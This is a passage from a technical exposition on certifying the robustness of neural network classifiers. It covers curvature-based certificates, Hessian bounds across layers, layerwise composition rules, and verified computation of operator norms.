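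The search's improvement over the closed form depends on how far the network's actual curvature falls below $K$, but a very loose $K$ also weakens the bound from the search. For a linear margin with $f(x_0) = G = 1$, the true distance is 1. With a curvature bound of 4, the closed form gives 0.5 and the dual bound is 0.661. With a curvature bound of 100, they are 0.132 and 0.141, because the multiplier is so small that the solution stays close to $x_0$ and the search collects little new information.

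### The algorithm

Singla and Feizi solve the problem with two nested loops. The inner loop holds $\eta$ fixed and takes up to 20 majorisation-minimisation steps. At the current point $x_k$, each step replaces $f$ with a quadratic that touches it there and is nowhere below it,

$$f(x_k) + \nabla f(x_k)^\top(x - x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}K\|x - x_k\|^2,$$

and jumps to the minimiser of the resulting bracket:

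$$x_{k+1} = \frac{x_0 + \eta K x_k - \eta\nabla f(x_k)}{1 + \eta K}.$$

No step can increase the true objective, and there is no step size to tune, since $K$ sets it.

The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ by bisection. The slope of $d$ is the margin at the inner solution, so the best $\eta$ is larger if the margin is positive and smaller if it is negative. Thirty bisections shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion. A stopping test with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ can end the search sooner.

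Run to full length, the convex optimisation takes 600 gradient evaluations for each rival class, while the closed form of Entesari and colleagues takes one. They still used the optimisation to compare their curvature bound with Singla and Feizi's on a six-layer MNIST network. Both bounds went through the same procedure, so any difference in radius came from the bounds themselves.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of classes. In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), Singla and Feizi later applied CRC to a small network with one hidden layer, placed on top of layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They took the minimum over rival classes, but found that this required too much computation for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so there they included only the ten classes with the highest scores. Strictly, those CIFAR-100 radii are therefore not certified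 against the other 90 classes.

### What an inexact minimum does to the proof

The lower bound requires the exact minimum of the bracket, but twenty steps only approximate it. Any point other than the minimiser gives a value at or above $d(\eta)$, so the computed bound may exceed the true distance and certify too large a radius.

Convergence is slowest when $\eta$ is near its limit. In the worst case, each inner step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimiser by $2\eta K/(1 + \eta K)$. Twenty steps reduce the error to about 0.03% of its starting size at $\eta K = 0.5$, but may leave 34% of it at $\eta K = 0.9$. When the search stops short on an input, $\eta$ ends up near its limit.

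Convexity supplies a repair. Below the limit the bracket curves upwards by at least $1 - \eta K$ in every direction, so if $\tilde{x}$ is the approximate solution and $g$ the bracket's gradient there, then

$$d(\eta) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x} - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(\tilde{x}) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2(1 - \eta K)}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed, and the resulting bound is valid, apart from rounding error, no matter how early the loop stops. The correction grows without bound as $\eta$ approaches $1/K$. Limiting $\eta$ to $0.99/K$ avoids this and reduces the radius by at most 0.5%, because $d$ is concave and starts at zero.

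*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* uses a simpler safeguard. It counts a certificate only if the gradient at the solution is at most $10^{-6}$, and otherwise sets the radius to zero. This threshold alone doesn't complete the proof, but it makes the missing correction negligible in most cases. For example, the correction is $5 \times 10^{-11}$ at $\eta K = 0.99$.

The distance $\|\tilde{x} - x_0\|$ that CRC reports omits the term $\eta f(\tilde{x})$, so it remains valid as long as that term is at least as large as the correction. The term is usually much larger than the correction when $\tilde{x}$ is well short of the boundary. When $\tilde{x}$ lands on the boundary, $f(\tilde{x}) \approx 0$ and there is almost no margin for error, so the "exact" distances depend most on accurate optimisation.

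### The worst point within a given radius

The same machinery solves a twin problem, which fixes a radius $\rho$ and looks for the lowest margin inside it:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_0\| \le \rho.$$

Its dual function, with a multiplier $\eta \ge 0$, is

$$\min_x \left[f(x) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(\|x - x_0\|^2 - \rho^2\right)\right].$$

The bracketed expression is convex in $x$ when $\eta \ge -m$. Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so the dual value is a lower bound on the worst margin, and a positive value certifies the prediction at radius $\rho$. If the minimiser lies at distance $\rho$, the added term is zero and the minimiser attains the lower bound, so no perturbation of that size lowers the margin further. This is Singla and Feizi's Theorem 2. An attack such as PGD may find the same point but doesn't provide a proof that it is the worst.

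Dividing CRC's bracket by its multiplier gives the attack's bracket, up to a constant, with the multiplier inverted. Both problems therefore follow the same path of solutions out from $x_0$. The certificate uses the point where the path meets the boundary, the attack uses the point where it reaches distance $\rho$, and either can fail because the path ends first. The attack has the advantage that we choose $\rho$, and any radius up to $G/(2K)$ gives a provably worst point. For example, with $G = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the guarantee extends to $\rho = 1$. For a larger $\rho$, the solution may fall inside the ball, but it is still a valid perturbation to try. CRT, the training method, uses the attack to generate its training inputs.

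### How often CRC finds the nearest point

On MNIST, Singla and Feizi counted the inputs for which the solution landed on the boundary, in networks trained with and without a penalty on the curvature bound:

| Layers | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.17% | 2.24% |
| 3 | 22.59% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 19.53% | 0.01% |

Without the penalty, exact certificates are rare for networks with two layers, and with four layers only one input in 10,000 has one. The penalty makes them common, but at every depth more than half of the inputs still lack one.

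These rates depend on the computed bound $K$, not on the networks' actual curvature. A failure may mean that the margin has high curvature or only that $K$ is a loose bound, and the counts don't show which.

The looseness probably matters more in the deeper networks, since a bound computed from the weights accumulates error over more layers. For all the inputs that fall short, replacing the reported distance with $\sqrt{2d^*}$ would enlarge the certificate without retraining.

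### Local curvature bounds

Singla and Feizi note that a local curvature bound $K_R$, valid within distance $R$ of $x_0$, can also replace $K$ here. If the inner minimisation is restricted to that ball, the bracket is convex for $\eta$ up to $1/K_R$, and the certified radius is the smaller of $R$ and the dual bound.

For a two-layer network, $K_R$ is fairly easy to compute. The input to a hidden neuron is a linear function of the image, so within the ball it changes by at most $R$ times the length of the neuron's weight vector. Take a sigmoid neuron with an input of 4 and a weight vector of length 1. For $R = 0.5$, its input stays between 3.5 and 4.5, where the sigmoid's second derivative lies between −0.027 and −0.011. The global bound must cover the full range, −0.096 to 0.096. In a deeper network, the inputs to later neurons are nonlinear functions of the image, so their ranges are harder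 to bound.

For two-layer networks with standard training, Singla and Feizi obtained an average certificate of 0.5847 with local bounds, about 17% higher than the 0.5013 they obtained with global ones. Local bounds help less when a network is trained to have a small $K$, because the curvature term already reduces its certified radius only slightly. They also require a new calculation for every input, whereas a global $K$ for a given pair of classes applies to the whole test set.

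## Bounding the Hessian of a whole network

Both the closed-form radius and the convex search need a value of $K$. Singla and Feizi obtain one by writing an exact formula for the Hessian and replacing every quantity that depends on the input with the largest value it could take for any input, so the result depends only on the weights.

### The Hessian as a sum over hidden layers

Take a network with one input and two hidden layers of one neuron each, $f(x) = w\,\sigma(v\,\sigma(ux))$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are weights and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Let $z_1 = ux$ and $z_2 = v\,\sigma(z_1)$ be the inputs to the two neurons. Differentiating twice gives

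$$f''(x) = \big[w\,\sigma'(z_2)\,v\big]\,\sigma''(z_1)\,u^2 \;+\; w\,\sigma''(z_2)\,\big[v\,\sigma'(z_1)\,u\big]^2.$$

Each neuron contributes one term, which is the product of the margin's sensitivity to the neuron's output, the activation's second derivative, and the square of the slope of the neuron's input with respect to $x$.

A full network has $H$ hidden layers. Layer $\ell$ computes $z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$ and $a^{(\ell)} = \sigma(z^{(\ell)})$, starting from $a^{(0)} = x$. A linear output layer then produces the scores, so the margin is $w^\top a^{(H)}$ plus a constant, where $w$ is the output weights of class $y$ minus those of class $t$. Singla and Feizi call a network with $H = 1$ a two-layer network.

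For a single neuron $j$ in any hidden layer, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2 a_j = \sigma''(z_j)\,\nabla z_j \nabla z_j^\top + \sigma'(z_j)\,\nabla^2 z_j.$$

The $\sigma''$ term is the curvature that this neuron creates, and the $\sigma'$ term passes on curvature from earlier layers. In the first layer $z_j$ is linear in $x$, so there is nothing to pass on. Working through the layers by induction, Singla and Feizi arrive at their Lemma 1, written here for the margin:

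$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{H} \big(J^{(\ell)}\big)^\top \,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(q^{(\ell)} \odot \sigma''(z^{(\ell)})\right) J^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $J^{(\ell)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell$, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of that layer's $z_j$ with respect to the image. The vector $q^{(\ell)}$ holds the derivatives of the margin with respect to the layer's outputs, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and diag places the result on the diagonal of a matrix. Both ingredients follow from simple recursions, one running forwards and the other backwards:

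$$J^{(1)} = W^{(1)}, \qquad J^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(z^{(\ell-1)})\big)\,J^{(\ell-1)},$$

$$q^{(H)} = w, \qquad q^{(\ell)} = \big(W^{(\ell+1)}\big)^\top \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(z^{(\ell+1)})\big)\,q^{(\ell+1)}.$$

The formula also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication.

The curvature along a unit direction $v$ is the sum over all hidden neurons of $q_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,(\nabla z_j^\top v)^2$. The square is never negative, so the sign of $q_j\sigma''(z_j)$ determines whether a neuron bends the margin upwards or downwards. A trained network usually has neurons of both kinds, and their contributions partly cancel. A bound that ignores signs does not account for this cancellation.

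### Two layers: enclosing the Hessian between two matrices

With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix $W$ and the sensitivities are the entries of $w$. If $W_i$ is the weight vector of hidden neuron $i$, the Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,W_i W_i^\top,$$

and only the factors $\sigma''(z_i)$ depend on the image. Suppose they always lie between $h_L$ and $h_U$. Giving each coefficient $w_i\sigma''(z_i)$ its largest possible value produces a matrix $P$, and giving each its smallest produces a matrix $N$. For positive $w_i$ the largest value is $w_i h_U$ and the smallest is $w_i h_L$; for negative $w_i$ it is the other way round.

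The difference $P - \nabla^2 f(x)$ is then a sum of the matrices $W_iW_i^\top$ with non-negative coefficients, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The same is true of $\nabla^2 f(x) - N$. The eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore lie, at every input, between the smallest eigenvalue of $N$, $m = \lambda_{\min}(N)$, and the largest eigenvalue of $P$, $M = \lambda_{\max}(P)$ (Singla and Feizi's Theorem 3).

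Take softplus, whose second derivative lies between 0 and 0.25, with first-layer weights $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ and output difference $w = (1, -1)$. The Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma''(z_1), -4\sigma''(z_2))$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $M = 0.25$ and $m = -1$. The Hessian reaches both limits, $M$ when $z_1 = 0$ and $m$ when $z_2 = 0$, so no tighter constants exist.

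The general formula for deep networks multiplies the largest second derivative, the squared operator norm of $W$ and the largest absolute output weight, giving $0.25 \times 4 \times 1 = 1$, so it bounds the eigenvalues only between −1 and 1. Since a certificate depends only on downward curvature, the general formula does as well as the two-layer bound for the pair as given. But if $t$ is the correct class and $y$ the rival, the margin changes sign and the two-layer limits become $m = -0.25$ and $M = 1$. For an input with margin 1 and gradient length 1, the closed-form radius is then 0.899 with the two-layer bound and 0.732 with the general one.

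The two-layer bound is rarely exact in a wide network. With 1,024 hidden neurons and 784 pixels, one image generally can't put every neuron at its worst value at once. Singla and Feizi still use $M$ and $m$ for all their two-layer networks because these bounds are tighter than those from the general formula.

### Any number of layers

With more hidden layers, the Jacobians and sensitivities also vary with the image, and the enclosing matrices are no longer available. Theorem 4 bounds the size of each factor instead. If $|\sigma'| \le g$ and $|\sigma''| \le h$ everywhere, then at every input

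$$\|\nabla^2 f(x)\| \;\le\; K = h \sum_{\ell=1}^{H} \big(r^{(\ell)}\big)^2 \max_j S^{(\ell)}_j,$$

where two recursions on the weights supply $r$ and $S$:

$$r^{(1)} = \|W^{(1)}\|, \qquad r^{(\ell)} = g\,\|W^{(\ell)}\|\,r^{(\ell-1)},$$

$$S^{(H)} = |w|, \qquad S^{(\ell)} = g\,\big|W^{(\ell+1)}\big|^\top S^{(\ell+1)}.$$

The bars around a vector or matrix mean the absolute value of each entry, and double bars around a matrix mean its operator norm.

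The proof first bounds the sensitivities, showing that $|q^{(\ell)}_j| \le S^{(\ell)}_j$. In the last hidden layer, $|q^{(\ell)}_j|$ equals $S^{(\ell)}_j$. In each earlier layer, $q_j$ is a sum of products of a weight, a slope and a sensitivity from the layer above. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and each slope is at most $g$, which gives the recursion for $S$.

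We have $\|J^{(\ell)}\| \le r^{(\ell)}$ because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and the norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, which here is at most $g$.

These two limits bound each layer's term in the sum from Lemma 1. The term's norm is at most $\|J^{(\ell)}\|^2$ times the largest $|q_j\,\sigma''(z_j)|$, which is at most $(r^{(\ell)})^2 \cdot h\max_j S^{(\ell)}_j$. The norm of the sum is at most the sum of the terms' norms, so adding these bounds over all layers gives the bound $K$.

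The bound depends on the activation only through $g$ and $h$, which can be computed exactly with calculus. If $s$ is the value of the sigmoid, its second derivative is $s(1-s)(1-2s)$, which is largest in absolute value at $s = (3 \pm \sqrt{3})/6$. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, so the second derivative of softplus is $s(1-s)$, which is at most 1/4. For tanh with value $\tau$, the second derivative is $-2\tau(1-\tau^2)$, which is largest in absolute value at $\tau = \pm 1/\sqrt{3}$.

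| Activation | Slope limit $g$ | Second-derivative limit $h$ | Input where $\lvert\sigma''\rvert$ peaks | Slope at that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.09623 | ±1.317 | 0.167 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.76981 | ±0.658 | 0.667 |

The two longer decimals are rounded up, as a valid limit requires.

### Why the bound loosens with depth

Each inequality in the proof can loosen the bound. The two recursions probably loosen it most, because their errors multiply from layer to layer.

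The recursion for $r$ multiplies operator norms, as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. In the earlier Lipschitz example, this assumption overestimated the stretch sixfold. Because $K$ contains the square of $r$, a sixfold error in $r$ becomes a factor of 36.

The recursion for $S$ loses the signs of the weights. Each entry sums contributions from every neuron in the layer above, which has 1,024 neurons in Singla and Feizi's networks. If the signs were random and the contributions equal in size, the true sum would typically be about 32 times smaller than the sum of absolute values.

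Both recursions also use the maximum slope $g$ for every neuron, while the last step uses the maximum second derivative $h$. As the table shows, no neuron can reach both maxima at once. This loosens the bound even when there are no signs or directions to lose. For $\tanh(\tanh(x))$, Theorem 4 gives $K = 1.54$, while the true curvature never exceeds about 1.04.

The last step also loosens the bound. Adding the layers' norms ignores cancellation between layers, and bounding the factors separately multiplies the largest stretch by the largest sensitivity even when they belong to different neurons. In the softplus example, changing $w$ to $(1, -0.1)$ tightens the true downward limit to −0.1, but the general formula still gives −1.

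Singla and Feizi measured the overall gap on MNIST. The table shows their sigmoid networks trained with CRT at $\gamma = 0$, which uses perturbed inputs but no penalty on $K$. For each pair of correct class and runner-up with at least 100 test images, they found the largest Hessian eigenvalue across those images. They then averaged these eigenvalues and the computed bounds over the same pairs.

| Layers | Largest observed curvature | Computed bound | Ratio | Accuracy under PGD, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 |
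|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 | 96.17% | 95.04% |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 171 | 90.26% | 0% |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 | 83.04% | 0% |

From two layers to four, the observed curvature rises 12-fold and the bound rises almost 4,800-fold. With the closed-form radius, certifying a distance of 0.5 requires a margin of more than $K/8$, which averages 9 for two-layer networks and about 43,000 for four-layer networks. The deeper networks still classify most images correctly under attack, so their certificates fail mainly because the bound is so large. For four-layer tanh networks, the ratio of the bound to the observed curvature is about 40,700, roughly ten times that of the sigmoid networks.

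These ratios may overstate how loose the bound is, because the observed curvature was measured only at the test images and could be much higher elsewhere, for instance near the decision boundary. The four-layer ratio is also uncertain because a figure caption in the same paper gives it as about 15,418, which doesn't match the tabulated values.

Singla and Feizi also tried replacing $g$ and $h$ with the largest slope and second derivative near each input, but saw no significant improvement. They took a single maximum over all neurons in all layers, so a few neurons near their limits would have been enough to cancel the benefit. Penalizing $K$ during training closes most of the gap. Entesari and colleagues instead build the bound layer by layer.

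Constraining the weights prevents the errors from compounding. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) derives the same kind of sum for networks whose hidden layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the Jacobians can't grow with depth. For each output score of a network with overall Lipschitz constant 1 and standard hidden layers, the paper's bound is at most $h$ times the number of hidden layers, or 3.08 for four hidden layers of tanh neurons. The paper uses its bound to verify controllers for physical systems such as a pendulum or a quadrotor.

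Wei and colleagues compared their bound with one for unconstrained networks on randomly initialised tanh networks of two to five layers. The bound for unconstrained networks grew much faster. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a trained classifier would lose under the constraint.

One step of their proof would also help with ordinary networks. They bound each entry of $q^{(\ell)}$ by the length of the whole vector, instead of adding absolute values. In Singla and Feizi's setting, that length is at most $\|w\|$ times the product of $g\|W^{(k)}\|$ over the later hidden layers. Both bounds are valid, so one could use the smaller at each layer with almost no extra computation. The length bound can be much smaller for early layers in a deep, wide network.

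### A quadratic substitute for two-layer ReLU networks

Theorems 3 and 4 don't apply to ReLU because of its kink. For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi replace each ReLU with a quadratic function that is valid near the input. As with the local curvature bounds, the input to each hidden neuron stays within a known range as long as the image moves by at most $\rho$. If this range excludes zero, the neuron is linear throughout it. Otherwise, the ReLU can be enclosed between two parabolas. On the range from −1 to 1, for example,

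$$\tfrac{1}{2}z(z+1) \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}(z+1)^2.$$

Using the lower parabola where $w_i$ is positive and the upper one where it is negative gives a quadratic function of the image that stays below the margin throughout the ball of radius $\rho$. The remaining problem is to find the nearest point where this quadratic equals zero. This problem may be non-convex, but the S-procedure efficiently solves problems with one quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint.

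The choice of $\rho$ matters because the parabolas are valid only inside the ball and become looser as it grows. If the computed distance exceeds $\rho$, the whole ball is safe and a larger $\rho$ is worth trying. If the distance is less than $\rho$, then $\rho$ should be reduced. Singla and Feizi choose $\rho$ by bisection between 0 and 5, although their paper swaps the two updates by mistake.

The quadratic method certified an average radius of 0.592 against the runner-up class on 150 correctly classified MNIST images, using a network with standard training. CROWN-Ada, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, certified 0.501 on the same network. Against a random class, the averages were 0.831 for the quadratic method and 0.685 for CROWN-Ada. The quadratic method took 2 to 4 seconds per image and CROWN-Ada about 0.2, but these times are only roughly comparable because the two programs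 process images differently.

The construction doesn't extend easily to deeper networks. The inputs to a second hidden layer would have quadratic bounds, so enclosing another ReLU between parabolas would produce polynomials of degree four, which the S-procedure can't handle.

### Operator norms that are safe to use in a proof

The formula for $K$ gives a proven bound only if the numbers that go into it are correct, and the operator norms are the difficult ones to compute. Singla and Feizi compute them with 25 steps of power iteration. This method starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$, which gradually turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. It then takes $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ as the norm.

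The operator norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, so in exact arithmetic the reported value approaches the norm from below. But a certificate needs a value at least as large as the norm. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.99)$ and a starting vector of $(1, 1)$, the estimate is still 0.27% too low after 25 steps. In a four-layer network, the last term of $K$ contains the squares of three such norms, and the same error in each would make that term 1.6% too small.

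Such an error is unlikely to produce a false certificate when the bound is thousands of times too large. The two-layer limits $M$ and $m$, which Singla and Feizi also compute by power iteration, have less slack because they can be exact. The error can also be much larger. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that power iteration may not converge to the norm if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

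Tobler and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit a small programming error in this calculation. An earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, used power iteration to compute Lipschitz constants. To avoid dividing by zero, its code added $10^{-9}$ to the length of the vector at each step, which made its estimates too low when the weights were very small. Tobler's group took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler's group found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

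Their own certifier also handles Lipschitz bounds, but it uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. The method comes from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). It combines two facts: the operator norm of $A^\top A$ is the square of that of $A$, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is never smaller than the operator norm. Starting from $A_0 = W$, compute $A_{k+1} = A_k^\top A_k$ several times. Then

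$$\|W\| \le \|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

For a 128 × 128 matrix, the Frobenius norm can be up to $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ times the operator norm. After 11 iterations, taking the roots reduces that factor to at most 1.0012. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ from the softplus example, whose norm is 2, the two methods close in from opposite sides:

| Iterations | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
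|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Repeated squaring soon produces enormous numbers, so implementations rescale the matrix at every step. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that every iterate gives an upper bound, and notes that this guarantee is lost unless the rescaling is undone at the end. Tobler and colleagues also truncate each matrix to 16 decimal places, measure the resulting error and add it to the bound. They round square roots upwards and do all the arithmetic with exact fractions. They use Dafny, a program verifier, to check that the code always returns a number at least as large as the norm, assuming a few standard facts about matrices as axioms.

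The guarantee barely weakened the certificates. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, while Leino and colleagues' unverified code certified 95.76%. The main drawback was computing time, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one. The calculation runs only once per network, and then each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

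*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) has since removed most of that delay by running Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on the rounding error. The CIFAR-10 norms then take 19.5 seconds to compute and agree with the exact calculation to about ten significant digits.

The same routine could supply the norms in Theorem 4, because it needs only the weight matrices. It would also work for the two-layer bound. If $c_i \ge 0$ are the coefficients in $P$, then $P = A^\top A$ with $A = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{c_i})\,W$, so $M = \|A\|^2$, and applying the same construction to $-N$ gives $-m$. Power iteration gives an estimate, which is enough during training. One run of Gram iteration afterwards would provide the values for the certificates.

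Verified norms don't account for rounding errors inside the network. Murray added a large constant to the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit execution it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The verified certifier still approved 9,549 images at radius 0.3, and at least 24 of them had a neighbour within that radius that the network classified differently.

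Murray closes this gap for Lipschitz certificates by bounding the rounding error over the whole ball around the input. The analysis requires activations that computers evaluate exactly, such as ReLU, which rules out sigmoid and tanh. Curvature certificates depend on smooth activations and use a computed gradient, so they would need error bounds for both to hold on real hardware.

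## Building the curvature bound layer by layer

In Theorem 4, Singla and Feizi start with a formula for the Hessian of the whole network and bound the formula's factors one at a time. Entesari and colleagues instead bound the curvature of a single layer, then extend the bound layer by layer to the output, using a rule for how curvature changes when one function feeds into another.

### The composition rule

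Let $f$ and $g$ be any two smooth functions, for the moment with no connection to the margin, and let $h(x) = f(g(x))$. Both may have several outputs, so each has a Jacobian, written $D$, in place of a gradient. Write $L$ for a function's Lipschitz constant and $K$ for the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian, which is its curvature bound. In the $\ell_2$ norm the rule is

$$K_h \;\le\; L_f K_g + K_f L_g^2.$$

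The proof needs only the chain rule, $Dh(x) = Df(g(x))\,Dg(x)$. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$, and add and subtract $Df(g(x))\,Dg(x')$:

$$Dh(x) - Dh(x') = Df(g(x))\,[Dg(x) - Dg(x')] + [Df(g(x)) - Df(g(x'))]\,Dg(x').$$

The norm of the first product is at most $L_f K_g\|x-x'\|$. In the second product, $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are at most $L_g\|x-x'\|$ apart, so the norm of the bracket is at most $K_f L_g\|x-x'\|$. The norm of $Dg(x')$ is at most $L_g$, so the norm of the second product is at most $K_f L_g^2\|x-x'\|$.

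Suppose $L_f = 3$, $L_g = 2$, $K_f = 0.5$ and $K_g = 1$. The curvature of the composition is then at most $3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2^2 = 5$. Doubling $L_g$ alone to 4 would raise the bound to 11, because $L_g$ is squared.

For a network, let $\ell_k$ and $\kappa_k$ be the Lipschitz constant and curvature bound of layer $k$ alone, and let $L_k$ and $K_k$ be those of everything before it. The rule becomes a recursion:

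$$K_{k+1} = \ell_k K_k + \kappa_k L_k^2, \qquad K_0 = 0, \quad L_0 = 1.$$

The curvature bound after layer $k$ is $\ell_k$ times the bound for the earlier layers, plus layer $k$'s own curvature bound times the square of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constant.

### The curvature of one layer

Entesari and colleagues use a general layer of the form $x \mapsto Ax + G\,\sigma(Wx)$. With $A = 0$ and $G = I$ it is an ordinary layer. With a nonzero $A$ it is a residual block, in which part of the input bypasses the activation. The Jacobian is

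$$A + G\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(Wx))\,W.$$

Subtracting the Jacobians at two inputs cancels $A$, so the bypass adds no curvature of its own, though it does affect the layer's Lipschitz constant. If $c$ is the largest value of $|\sigma''|$ and $W_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$, then $\sigma'$ at that neuron changes by at most $c\,\|W_i\|$ per unit of input change. This gives

$$\kappa = c\,\|G\|\,\|W\|\,\max_i \|W_i\|.$$

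Flattening the Jacobian into a long vector gives a tighter value. Its entries are linear in $\sigma'(Wx)$, so the flattened Jacobian is a one-layer network with $\sigma'$ as its activation, and any method for bounding Lipschitz constants applies to it. For an ordinary layer, the result is $\kappa = c\,\|TW\|$, where $T$ is a diagonal matrix holding the lengths $\|W_i\|$ of the weight vectors. For example, in a layer with five neurons, four might have weight vector $(1, 0)$ and one $(0, 1.5)$. The operator norm of $W$ is 2 and the longest weight vector has length 1.5, so the simple formula gives $3c$. The flattened one gives $2.25c$, because $\|TW\| = 2.25$.

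The layerwise bound isn't automatically smaller than the 2020 one. Recall the softplus network with $W = \mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ and output weights $w = (1,-1)$, for which Theorem 4 gives 1, the exact value. Treating the output as a separate layer multiplies the hidden layer's curvature, 1, by the length of $w$, which gives 1.41. The remedy is to treat the last hidden layer and the output as a single block with $G = w^\top$, as Entesari and Fazlyab do in their later paper. The flattened bound is then

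$$c\,\|\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\|\,\|W\|,$$

which equals 1 here and, for a network with one hidden layer, can never exceed Theorem 4's value. With $w = (1, -0.1)$ it falls to 0.5, while Theorem 4 still gives 1 and the true maximum is 0.25.

### Loop transformation

The recursion also uses the squared Lipschitz constants of the layers before each point. Multiplying operator norms gives valid constants but doesn't use the fact that the usual activations never decrease. A tanh neuron's slope lies between 0 and 1, but a proof that uses only its Lipschitz constant allows for slopes from −1 to 1, twice the range.

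Loop transformation, a device from control theory, exploits the difference. It splits the activation into a straight line and a remainder:

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z + \psi(z).$$

The slope of $\psi$ lies between −½ and ½, so its Lipschitz constant is only ½. For a network $G\,\sigma(Wx)$, the linear parts combine into one matrix, and the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|GW\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|G\|\,\|W\|.$$

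Since $\|GW\| \le \|G\|\,\|W\|$, this bound is never worse than the product of the norms. In the earlier Lipschitz example, the norms of the two matrices multiply to 9, but the combined matrix has norm 1.5. With a tanh layer between the matrices, loop transformation gives a bound of $0.75 + 4.5 = 5.25$, still well above the true constant of 1.5. The curvature recursion squares the Lipschitz bound, so it uses 27.6 instead of 81.

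The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\|G\|\|W\|$ means that one layer of activations can at most halve the bound, but these reductions can compound in a deep network. Entesari and colleagues use LipLT, a method that Fazlyab and others published in 2023, which expands the whole network into its linear paths before taking norms. With four tanh layers, the Lipschitz bound can fall by a factor of up to 16. The bound doesn't improve if each matrix stretches most in exactly the direction that the next one does.

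*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) adapts LipLT to small input regions, where each neuron has its own range of slopes. Subtracting the midpoint of each range can make the bound worse than the product of norms. In the paper's two-neuron example, one neuron's slopes run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other's from 0.6 to 0.7. The product of norms gives 6.22, but subtracting the midpoints gives 6.56, because the midpoint and the width of the range are largest at different neurons and the bound adds their separate worst cases. Subtracting half of each neuron's largest slope gives 6.09 and is provably never worse than the product. The best possible choice of what to subtract gives 5.96 in this example.

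Tighter Lipschitz constants require more computation. LipSDP solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices, which becomes very slow for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks this program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. The method also gives constants for any run of consecutive layers, which the recursion needs. On very small regions, its estimates approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, and no valid bound can be smaller than that norm.

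### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so does every stretch of the network, and the recursion becomes a plain sum:

$$K = \sum_k \kappa_k.$$

For three layers that each have curvature 1, the recursion gives bounds of 1, 6 and 28 if every layer's Lipschitz constant is 2, and 1, 2 and 3 if every constant is 1. With constants of 1, the bound grows in proportion to depth, as does the similar bound that Wei and colleagues later derived for controllers. Constraining the constants to 1 also removes the most computationally demanding part of the calculation, which is computing them.

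### Anchored constants

A certificate for one image compares every other input with that image. It never compares two arbitrary inputs with each other, so a constant that covers all pairs is stronger than necessary. The anchored constant of Entesari and colleagues therefore fixes one of the two points at $x$:

$$L_f(x) = \sup_{x' \ne x} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

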